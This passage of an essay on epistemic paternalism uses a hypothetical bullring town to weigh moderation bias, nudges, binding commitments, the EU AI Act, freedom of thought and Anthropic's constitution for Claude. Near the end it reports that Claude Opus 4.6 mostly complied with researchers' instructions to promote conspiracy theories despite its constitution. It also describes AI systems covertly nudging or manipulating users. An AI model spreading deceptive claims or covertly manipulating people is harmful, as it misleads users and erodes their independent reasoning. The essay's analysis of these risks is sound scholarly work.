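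| Total removed | 18 | 42 |

The opponents lose 2.3 times as many photographs under a rule that treats everybody alike. But the totals would be the same if each side had forged ten photographs and the moderators had wrongly removed 3.4 percent of the opponents' genuine ones, which would be plain bias. Anyone who saw only the bottom row of the table couldn't tell which of the two had happened.

To prove bias, researchers need to compare how the moderators treat people on opposite sides who behave the same way. They could turn the swap test into an experiment by submitting pairs of posts that are equally well or badly supported but take opposite sides, then comparing how many the moderators remove from each side. They could also compare mistakes by having a balanced panel review the genuine posts removed from each side.

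A rule can be biased even if moderators enforce it perfectly, because someone has to choose which conduct to forbid. Suppose one side mostly forges photographs while the other mostly puts misleading captions on real ones. Under a rule against forgery alone, moderators would reach the same verdict on any forged photograph if the sides were swapped, but the side using captions could mislead people freely. The council would then need to show that forgeries damage the town's reflection more than misleading captions do. That may not be true, since true but misleading stories, like the one about the doctor who died after his vaccination, did far more than flagged falsehoods to put people off vaccines.

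### A minimum that most people could accept

People disagree about evidence as well as values, so one approach is to look for minimal rules that almost nobody would reject. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, proposes such rules for AI systems that gather, check and pass on knowledge. The aim is for these systems to serve society's goals for knowledge, but society has no single set of goals. Some people want almost unlimited free speech and others want limits on harmful speech. Protecting a shared stock of verified knowledge might require central moderators, but cultures differ about which evidence and which authorities to trust.

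They suggest that people could at least aim for "procedural consensus", making such systems transparent, accountable to society, open to revision and decentralised, so that no single body owns them. These conditions would have ruled out what the company did in the bullring town, since it changed the feed secretly and answered to nobody. The conditions also pass the swap test, and believers can accept them without giving up much. For example, someone who thinks her scripture is final can still want the town's encyclopaedia to be open to correction.

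The conditions aren't perfectly neutral. Some Aboriginal Australian communities, for example, restrict certain sacred knowledge to people who have gone through initiation, so full transparency would harm them. Marchal and colleagues would give communities a say over how AI systems use their knowledge, which helps, but only by limiting transparency. The conditions can also conflict, because it is harder to hold anybody accountable for a system's mistakes if nobody owns it. A system that is open to revision also needs a rule about who may revise it, and people will fight over that rule when it affects a contested entry, such as the one on bullfighting.

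A more serious weakness is that the minimum protects too little. The town could have five news feeds that have different owners, are open about their methods, answer to their subscribers and are ready to change, but are all full of forgeries. Marchal and colleagues themselves want much more than the minimum. They think AI systems should be truthful, admit the limits of their knowledge and revise beliefs in response to evidence, and they suggest that all systems might refuse to create clear and immediate risks to public health. These additions would make the systems more useful for reflection, but each relies on standards that some people reject. For instance, deciding what endangers public health requires a view about which medical evidence to trust.

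The council therefore has to trade neutrality against protection, but it can give a fair amount of protection before it has to take sides about how to live. It can justify its rules without any view about bulls and apply them the same way if the two camps swap places. It can also publish how often the rules affect each camp and how often they produce mistakes, and choose the less burdensome of two equally effective methods. These steps don't guarantee that the ring will keep as many supporters.

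The council can't be neutral towards people who hold that nobody may question their values. A sect that asks its adult members to avoid hostile books can keep doing so under these rules. If it needs the library to remove the books, or needs its children never to find out that people leave, the council has to refuse, because it judges that being able to discover a mistake matters more than protecting a creed. The Peircean argument gives the sect's members a reason to share this judgment, since they too want their beliefs to be true, but they can reject the judgment without contradicting themselves.

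The resident who loves the bullring, by contrast, wants to keep something she values but has trouble putting into words. Her disadvantage comes partly from how the council runs its meetings. If speakers can tell stories as well as cite studies, her thirty summers in the same two seats can count as evidence of what the town would lose.

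## When does protecting reflection become paternalism?

Marta, another resident of the bullring town, pays for a news feed that hides every post against bullfighting. She knows what it hides, and she chose it because she likes a quiet breakfast. The council worries that subscribers like her are forgetting how to listen to the other side, so it proposes requiring every feed in town to show both sides. The rule would apply equally to a feed that hid posts by bullfighting fans, so it passes the swap test. Marta still objects, because she never asked for help and thinks what she reads is her own business.

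She is accusing the council of paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin says that a person acts paternalistically towards someone else if he interferes with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because he believes it will be good for them. *Epistemic paternalism* applies this idea to belief: it means interfering with how people inquire, without their consent, in order to improve their beliefs or reasoning. The council's proposal fits this description.

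A ban on what the company did to the town's feed is less clearly paternalistic. Dworkin (1971), in *Paternalism*, compares laws against pollution with laws against making cigarettes. Both restrict a manufacturer to protect other people, but only the cigarette law is paternalistic, because smokers could protect themselves by not smoking, whereas people can't choose to stop breathing dirty air. Banning the company's change to the feed is like banning pollution, because the company made it secretly and residents couldn't avoid it. Marta's feed is more like a cigarette, since she knows what she is getting and can cancel at any time.

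### Keeping evidence from juries

The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea of epistemic paternalism in 1991, and his main example was the criminal trial. American courts generally don't let prosecutors use a defendant's past crimes to show that he is the sort of person who would commit this one. Past crimes can be relevant, though, and we normally think people should judge a question on all the available evidence. Goldman's explanation was that jurors give such evidence too much weight, so they are more likely to reach the truth without it.

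Suppose the other evidence makes it 20 percent likely that a man committed a burglary, which is odds of 1 to 4. An earlier conviction should double the odds to 2 to 4, or 33 percent. Jurors who overreact and multiply the odds by twenty end up at 83 percent. If they never hear about the conviction, they stay at 20 percent, which is much closer to the right answer. But jurors who only triple the odds reach 43 percent, and hiding the conviction from them would make their judgment slightly worse. Goldman's argument therefore works only if jurors overreact badly, which has to be tested.

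In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) extends the argument beyond the courtroom. He argues that people overestimate how well they reason, so they can see why others should take intellectual advice but not why they should take it themselves. If he is right, the people who need help won't accept it when it is only offered. One example of epistemic paternalism is a health department that, because doctors trust their own judgment too much, requires them to use a statistical model when they make a diagnosis.

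In *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, Croce explains that Ahlstrom-Vij thinks such interference is justified if it meets two conditions. The *burden-of-proof condition* requires evidence that, compared with the alternatives, it is "highly likely that everyone does or will benefit". The *alignment condition* requires that any moral or practical reasons also favour the interference, or at least don't count against it.

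The first condition is hard to meet. The town's course on fake news would fail because it mainly made people suspicious. The council's plan for Marta would probably fail too, because Nyhan and colleagues found no change in attitudes when they showed Facebook users fewer like-minded posts.

The second condition is hard to apply. Interfering takes away Marta's choice, and that is always at least a small reason against it. The council can hardly ever interfere if any such reason is enough to stop it. If strong reasons can outweigh small ones, somebody has to weigh them, which the condition was supposed to avoid. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that strong reasons for improving people's beliefs may sometimes outweigh weak practical reasons.

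Goldman also wanted evidence that whoever controls the information is an expert. Croce argues that this isn't enough. She imagines a brilliant but absent-minded mathematician who advises a student to work through a famous solved problem as if it were unsolved, so that he will understand it fully. A week later the mathematician has forgotten her advice, sees him struggling, and tells him the answer. She is an expert, but she pays no attention to what he needs in order to learn. Croce thinks a justified paternalist needs that kind of attention as well as knowledge. A good teacher may be able to pay it to thirty pupils, but a council would find this much harder with ten thousand residents.

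Hiding evidence can also have unforeseen effects. Suppose the council suppresses a misleading audit of the bullring because residents would draw the wrong conclusion about the bullring's profits. An accountant in the town might have noticed that one of the suppliers listed in the audit belongs to the mayor's brother. The council's experts may be right about the profits and still keep the town from discovering a fraud.

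### Mill's objection and Bullock's dilemma

Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first is that adults usually know their own interests better than officials do, so interference tends to backfire. Dworkin says this supports only a presumption against interfering, because officials sometimes do know better. The second is that choosing for oneself has value even when one chooses badly. Mill added that people's mental powers, like their muscles, improve only with use. This is a particular problem for anyone who wants to protect reflection, because a council that sifts information for people may weaken the ability it hopes to save.

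Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, asks why better beliefs should count as a benefit. If they are good because they improve wellbeing, then a paternalist who cares about wellbeing must sometimes give people worse beliefs. A doctor could lie about a sugar pill if the lie relieved her patient's pain, and a government could exaggerate the dangers of drugs if this kept people healthy. If better beliefs are valuable whether or not they improve anyone's life, it is hard to see why they should override a patient's wish not to hear her diagnosis.

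Either answer causes trouble for the council. If it wants to make Marta happier, and she is happier with her feed as it is, it should leave her alone. If it wants her to reason better regardless of her happiness, it owes her an explanation of why that should matter more to her than an ordinary pleasure such as breakfast. The council may do better to argue that it isn't being paternalistic, or that its kind of paternalism is easier to accept.

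### Other people have to live with the result

The rule about past crimes protects the defendant as well as the jurors' judgment. Bullock calls such cases "mixed" because the court also has a reason unrelated to improving jurors. The council could similarly argue that if Marta votes on the bullring after hearing one side, her neighbours have to live with the result. A town's ability to reason together is a shared good, like clean air, and even Mill allowed society to stop people from harming others.

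This is a good argument for punishing people who forge photographs or threaten speakers at a public meeting. But it justifies too much when the council applies it to Marta, because nearly everything she does with her mind affects the town a little, even whether she reads the newspaper. If such small effects were enough to justify interference, none of her thinking would be private.

Mill admitted that a person's bad habits can affect the people around her, but thought society should usually tolerate this for the sake of freedom. The exception was someone who broke a definite duty to others. He would have punished a policeman for being drunk on duty, but not a man just for being drunk. By this standard, the town may require jurors and council members to hear both sides before they decide, because they have accepted power over other people. Marta has a vote too, but democracies don't make voters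 prove that they have listened, and a government with that power could use it to disqualify its opponents.

### Consent in advance

People sometimes agree to interference because they don't trust their future selves. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until they had sailed past the Sirens, and Dworkin uses the story to show how someone might consent to paternalism beforehand. *Epistemic Paternalism* (Bernal and Axtell, 2020) gives the example of scientists running a blinded trial, who agree not to know which patients are getting the drug because knowing might bias them. Perhaps the town's residents could likewise vote for balanced feeds while they are calm, before the next campaign begins.

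But each scientist agreed to the trial herself, whereas Marta may have voted against the rule, and her neighbours can't consent for her. People born later won't have voted at all. A defender might say that Marta would have agreed if she had been fully informed and rational. That brings back Carlsmith's problem of deciding which idealised Marta to consult, and the council would be tempted to choose the one who agreed with it.

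The argument works much better when people bind only themselves. Marta could ask her feed's owner to show her one good opposing argument every Sunday and to make her wait a day before she can turn the setting off. The council could require companies to offer such settings. But the settings wouldn't reach people who see no need for help, and those people were Ahlstrom-Vij's reason for supporting paternalism.

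### A capacity or an outcome

The council could also argue that it only wants Marta to remain able to think, which seems more respectful than steering her towards a particular view. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, whose argument Croce reports, suggests that a small violation of someone's autonomy today may be justified if it gives her more autonomy later. Dworkin similarly allowed paternalism that preserved a wider range of freedom for the person it restricted. When a teacher refuses to give a pupil the answer to a geometry problem, she interferes with his inquiry so that he can solve later problems without her.

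This is persuasive for children, who can't yet choose whether to have the ability, but weaker for adults. Marta may have argued about bullfighting for thirty years and decided she has heard enough. She can still change her mind, so the council would be forcing her to use a capacity she hasn't lost. Galston's right to live an unexamined life covers her, and so does the more ordinary right to stop examining one question.

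Officials also can't directly observe a person's capacity for reflection, and they can easily assume that someone who keeps reaching the wrong conclusion must be thinking badly. If they test capacity by checking whether people agree with them, they are protecting an outcome rather than the capacity to reflect. The argument gives the council good reason to keep alternatives within Marta's reach, but not to make her read them.

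### Bans, nudges and boosts

The council has gentler tools than a ban. A *nudge*, such as making a balanced feed the default, changes how choices are presented to steer behaviour without forbidding anything. A *boost*, such as an evening class in checking claims, teaches a skill people can use or ignore. In their 2017 paper *Nudging and Boosting*, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff pointed out that a nudge can work on people who never notice it, but a boost needs their cooperation, so they have to know about it. The effect of a boost should also last after the teaching stops, whereas people may go back to their old habits when a nudge is removed.

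| Measure in the town | Who decides | What residents can refuse | What residents can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on one-sided feeds | The council | Nothing | The rule, but no longer the feeds it forbids |
| Nudge: a balanced feed by default | Whoever sets the default | The default, if they notice it | Often only the result |
| Boost: a free evening class | Teachers choose the skill, and residents decide how to use it | The class and the skill | The whole lesson |
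| Removing manipulation: a ban on secret changes to feeds | The council defines manipulation, and residents choose what to read | Any feed | An influence that was hidden before |

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff saw boosts, which teach skills, as safer than nudges when officials don't know what people want or when people have reason to distrust the officials. Whoever designs a nudge has to decide which choice to steer residents toward. But nudges can help people who have no time or wish to learn a skill. Boosts can also become coercive or partisan. Pupils can't refuse a compulsory course, and a course that covered only the tricks used by bullfighting's defenders would be propaganda.

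The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped develop nudge theory, argues that nudges are inevitable. Every form needs a layout and every feed needs an order, so people are always being influenced, and officials may as well influence them for the better. He adds that officials should do this openly and without manipulation. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that even if defaults are unavoidable, they do not require a planner. Many old cities took shape gradually as people built what they needed, without an overall design, and it is misleading to call that urban planning just because the cities ended up with a street layout.

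### Nudges from machines

Koralus is especially concerned that a central nudge can interrupt how people learn, even when it helps today. In science and in markets, many people independently try things, notice what goes wrong and adjust. An employer who enrols staff in a pension plan by default will probably get more of them to save, but they may learn less about managing money. If the economy changes and the plan becomes a bad choice, fewer of them will be ready to notice.

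AI could make nudges much more precise. Warning labels on sugary drinks have little effect on people with poor self-control and a stronger effect on people who didn't need them, and Sunstein has suggested that AI could tailor such interventions to each person. Koralus thinks this would undermine the openness that Sunstein himself demands. Residents can complain together about a poster that the council puts on every wall, but they can't easily compare nudges if each of them privately gets a different one. A general notice that the system may contain nudges would help them about as little as a cookie banner does.

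AI could also nudge people in almost every part of life. People partly discover what they value by making decisions, so someone who makes most of her decisions through an AI system could slowly take on the priorities of whoever designed it. Koralus fears that "soft paternalism" could become a soft totalitarianism. There isn't much direct evidence for this prediction yet. In the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, a chatbot's covert arguments barely changed people's opinions, but that chatbot didn't arrange the choices they faced throughout the day.

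His alternative is an AI that asks questions as Socrates did. He says a judgment is in *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek word for a question, if a person would keep it after considering the relevant questions. Imagine a man in a hurry who always orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same meal after thinking about it for an hour. Then the delivery app shows him a banner with today's most popular dishes, he worries about missing out, and he orders something he wouldn't choose on reflection. Every dish is still on the menu, but the app has made it harder for him to act on his own reasons.

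In Koralus's view, a good philosophy tutor does the opposite. She makes sure a student faces the central questions, then lets him reach different answers from hers. An AI tutor might ask Marta whether her feed would hide a post by a vet she trusts, and whether she minds. If she didn't mind, the tutor would leave her feed alone.

The proposal's weak point is the choice of questions, because an assistant that always asked about the bulls' pain and never about the breeders' jobs could steer people without asserting anything. Koralus accepts this and says the system must aim at truth, but then users have to trust whoever built it. To reduce that risk, he wants people to own and control their systems, keep their conversations private, and choose among competing sets of questions. Marta could then choose the set written by the bullfighting club, so the proposal protects her from other people's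 steering much better than from her own narrowness. An opponent of paternalism would want roughly that limit.

Koralus treats the dialogues that reduced belief in conspiracy theories as an early sign that AI can change minds while respecting autonomy. These dialogues don't test his proposal, because the AI argued for a fixed conclusion and could promote conspiracy theories about as effectively as it reduced belief in them.

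### Promises that nobody can take back

The case for interfering is stronger when someone is about to give up her ability to change her mind. Suppose Marta tells her AI assistant to hide every argument against bullfighting for the rest of her life, and to refuse if she ever asks it to stop. Until now, such vows have depended on willpower or pressure from other people, but an AI could enforce one perfectly.

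Paul Christiano leaned towards "paternalistic" limits on binding commitments because of vows like this. He thought most of the loss from the easier failures of deliberation would come from people locking in a poor view. Citizens of a democracy could also do this to themselves, so he didn't think dictators were the main danger.

Mill made a similar exception when he argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sold himself into slavery, because freedom can't include the freedom to give it up altogether. Modern law has milder versions. In the 1940s the actress Olivia de Havilland left Warner Bros. with the help of a California law that stops employers from enforcing a personal service contract for more than seven years. The law still lets actors stay with one studio for life. A nun can likewise keep her vows until she dies, and commits no crime if she leaves. AI makes this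 approach harder because a machine can enforce a promise without a court, so lawmakers would have to require companies to build in a way out.

Such limits could still let people bind themselves in advance. Odysseus needed ropes that would hold, but only until the danger had passed, when his crew untied him. Similarly, a law could let Marta lock her filter and make her wait thirty days when she asks to remove it, as long as the assistant then obeys. The delay would keep her from removing the filter on a passing impulse, while still letting her undo the lock if she later finds it was a mistake.

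No fixed period will suit everyone. A recovering gambler may want a longer lock, and someone about to visit a friend in Elsa's cult may have good reason to trust her present self more than the self who comes back. Christiano suggested making such restrictions temporary and relaxing them once people showed enough competence, but somebody would have to judge that competence. A limit on permanent locks is still easier to justify than the council's rule for Marta's breakfast, because it interferes only with attempts to rule out later choices.

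### How three existing texts draw the line

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A company can break the rule even if it didn't intend its system's effect. But the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause someone significant harm. The rule aims to prevent harm and doesn't promote any ideal of how people should think. Ordinary persuasion and Marta's feed both remain legal.

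The requirement of significant harm creates a problem for the bullring town. The Act's preamble mainly describes harm to people's health or finances. If the company secretly turned voters against the ring and the council closed it, breeders could lose their living, which might count. If the company used the same trick to keep the ring open, only the bulls would suffer, not people. So the same manipulation might be illegal when used to close the ring and legal when used to keep it open. A rule against the conduct regardless of harm would pass the swap test, but it would also ban many trivial tricks.

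The ban has applied since February 2025, and national authorities enforce it. Fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, became available in August 2025, but several governments missed that month's deadline for naming the authorities that would impose them.

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty from 1966, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may limit how people act on their beliefs, for example to protect public safety, but may never limit the freedom to hold them. In a 2021 report to the General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, divided freedom of thought into four parts. People should be able to keep their thoughts private, should not be punished for them, and should be free from impermissible attempts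 to alter them. Governments should also create conditions in which people can think freely, for instance through education and access to information.

Three of these parts forbid damage, and the last promotes a condition for reflection. Shaheed suggested looking at consent, concealment, unequal power and harm to decide which attempts to alter thoughts are impermissible. The company's secret change to the feed does badly on the first three. Enforcement is weak, however. Shaheed's report is only advice, and the treaty binds governments, not companies, so the town would need its government to act. A committee of experts reviews governments' reports and hears complaints from individuals in countries that allow this. The United States doesn't allow it, and the committee can't force anyone to comply.

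The AI company Anthropic goes further in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how its AI model Claude should behave. The constitution forbids Claude to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or biases to persuade them. It offers a rule of thumb much like Christman's test: if a person would be upset to learn how Claude was influencing her, that is a warning sign of manipulation. It also says Claude should offer balanced views where relevant, encourage independent thinking, and help people be "smarter and saner" by their own lights. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could make a whole society think alike.

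Askell and colleagues accept some kinds of dependence. It is reasonable for people to rely on doctors and encyclopedias they can't check if the source is reliable and they would stop trusting it if it weren't. Askell and colleagues also let businesses that build products with Claude change some of its defaults, including its balance on political topics. The bullfighting club could therefore build a one-sided assistant, as long as it didn't deceive users in harmful ways.

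Anthropic enforces these standards on itself. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the document to create training data and to rank Claude's answers. It has promised to disclose where Claude's behaviour falls short. But manipulating users is not among the seven "hard constraints" that Claude must never break, so much depends on the model's judgment. Claude Opus 4.6, released soon after the constitution, mostly obeyed when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories, even though the constitution bars businesses from making Claude give users false information that could deceive them. Training had therefore not made the model follow the constitution reliably.

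In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues welcome the constitution's openness but note that it gives little detail about how training works. They also ask how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to a researcher investigating the company or a user comparing Claude with its competitors. The constitution doesn't mention human rights, although Anthropic's earlier version referred to the Universal Declaration. An outside standard like that would give critics something to appeal to that the company couldn't rewrite.

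### Who decides what counts as bad reasoning?

*A puzzle of epistemic paternalism* (Aird, 2022) argues that the institutions with enough power to control misinformation are the ones we should least want to have that power. A lone scientist can't clear false stories about a virus from the internet, but a government or a large platform can remove many of them. Aird cites a study in which sharing of fake news on Facebook fell by 75 percent after the company banned advertising by fake news sites. The same tools would work against true stories that embarrassed the company or the government. Goldman had also warned against trusting the state with this sort of control.

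Both sides in a recent American conflict think their opponents have abused such power. During the pandemic, Biden administration officials pressed social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 that they considered false. Researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere had also reported misleading posts about the 2020 election to the platforms. Critics call this censorship and say officials and academics treated disagreement as misinformation. They have some good evidence. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made, then stopped in May, when scientists and officials were taking a laboratory origin more seriously. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, told Congress in 2024 that senior officials had repeatedly pressured the company over COVID posts, including jokes.

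The researchers reply that they had no power to remove anything. By their own count, platforms acted on about 35 percent of the election links the researchers reported, mostly by adding labels, and removed 13 percent. The researchers also point out that criticising a false claim is free speech too. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit against the officials because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had harmed them. The Court didn't decide whether the pressure was lawful, though three justices thought it probably wasn't.

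Donald Trump took up the critics' cause on his first day back in office in January 2025, with an order against federal censorship. In April the State Department closed an office that tracked foreign disinformation. That month the National Science Foundation said it would stop funding anti-misinformation research that could be used to restrict protected speech, and it cancelled hundreds of grants on this and other subjects. In December the government barred five Europeans from the country, including a former EU commissioner and the heads of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, was a legal US resident. He sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. In February 2026, Republicans on a House committee accused the EU of pressing platforms to censor Americans.

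Supporters of these measures argue that taxpayers shouldn't fund work that helps platforms suppress legal opinions, and that nobody has a right to a grant or a visa. Opponents answer that the government is now punishing people for their views about what platforms should allow, and destroying evidence that both sides need. Misinformation researchers themselves found that fact-checks and media literacy tips can make people doubt true news, a finding that should matter to critics of such programmes.

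Each side has a point against the other. Officials use the state's power to punish one side of an argument when they threaten a platform over a lawful post, and also when they expel a campaigner for asking platforms to remove posts. Declining to fund a research project is much less serious, because the researcher can still look for money elsewhere. But a government that cancels grants because it dislikes what the results might support makes it harder for people to discover that the government is wrong.

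### What the courtroom has that the platforms lack

Aird concludes that nobody can safely use epistemic paternalism against misinformation on a large scale. That may be too pessimistic, because courts keep evidence from jurors every day and most people accept the practice. The differences between a judge and a platform suggest which safeguards the council would need.

Courts follow published rules that describe kinds of evidence without favouring either side's conclusion. The council should likewise forbid conduct, such as forging photographs or secretly changing a feed, but never a view about bulls. When a judge excludes evidence, lawyers for both sides know what the jury won't hear, and they can object at the time and appeal to a higher court afterwards. Someone whose post a platform removes should also find out why and be able to appeal to people whom neither the platform nor the mayor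 can dismiss. Outside researchers should have access to the records, including samples of personalised nudges, because people can't contest interference that no one else can see.

A judge's control also ends with the trial, after which jurors can look up anything they like. Restrictions in the town should expire too, unless the council can show that they have made residents better at judging new claims. Greater agreement with the council would not be evidence of this. Dworkin put the burden of proof on the authorities, and thought they should use an alternative that doesn't restrict liberty if there is one, even if it costs more. For adults, that usually means trying disclosure and voluntary classes before removing anything.

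Some of this is slow, but a false rumour can start a riot in an afternoon. The council might need emergency powers to remove such a rumour, with a review within days and a public record of what it removed. The reviewers could also be biased, and adding more layers of review would not completely solve that. It helps to choose reviewers from both camps, replace them regularly, and leave newspapers free to criticise them.

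Under these rules, the council could require the owner of Marta's feed to list what the feed hides and to let her cancel it or switch off the filter whenever she wants. The council could also invite her to the evening class, but it would have to accept her decision if she stayed at home with the same feed.
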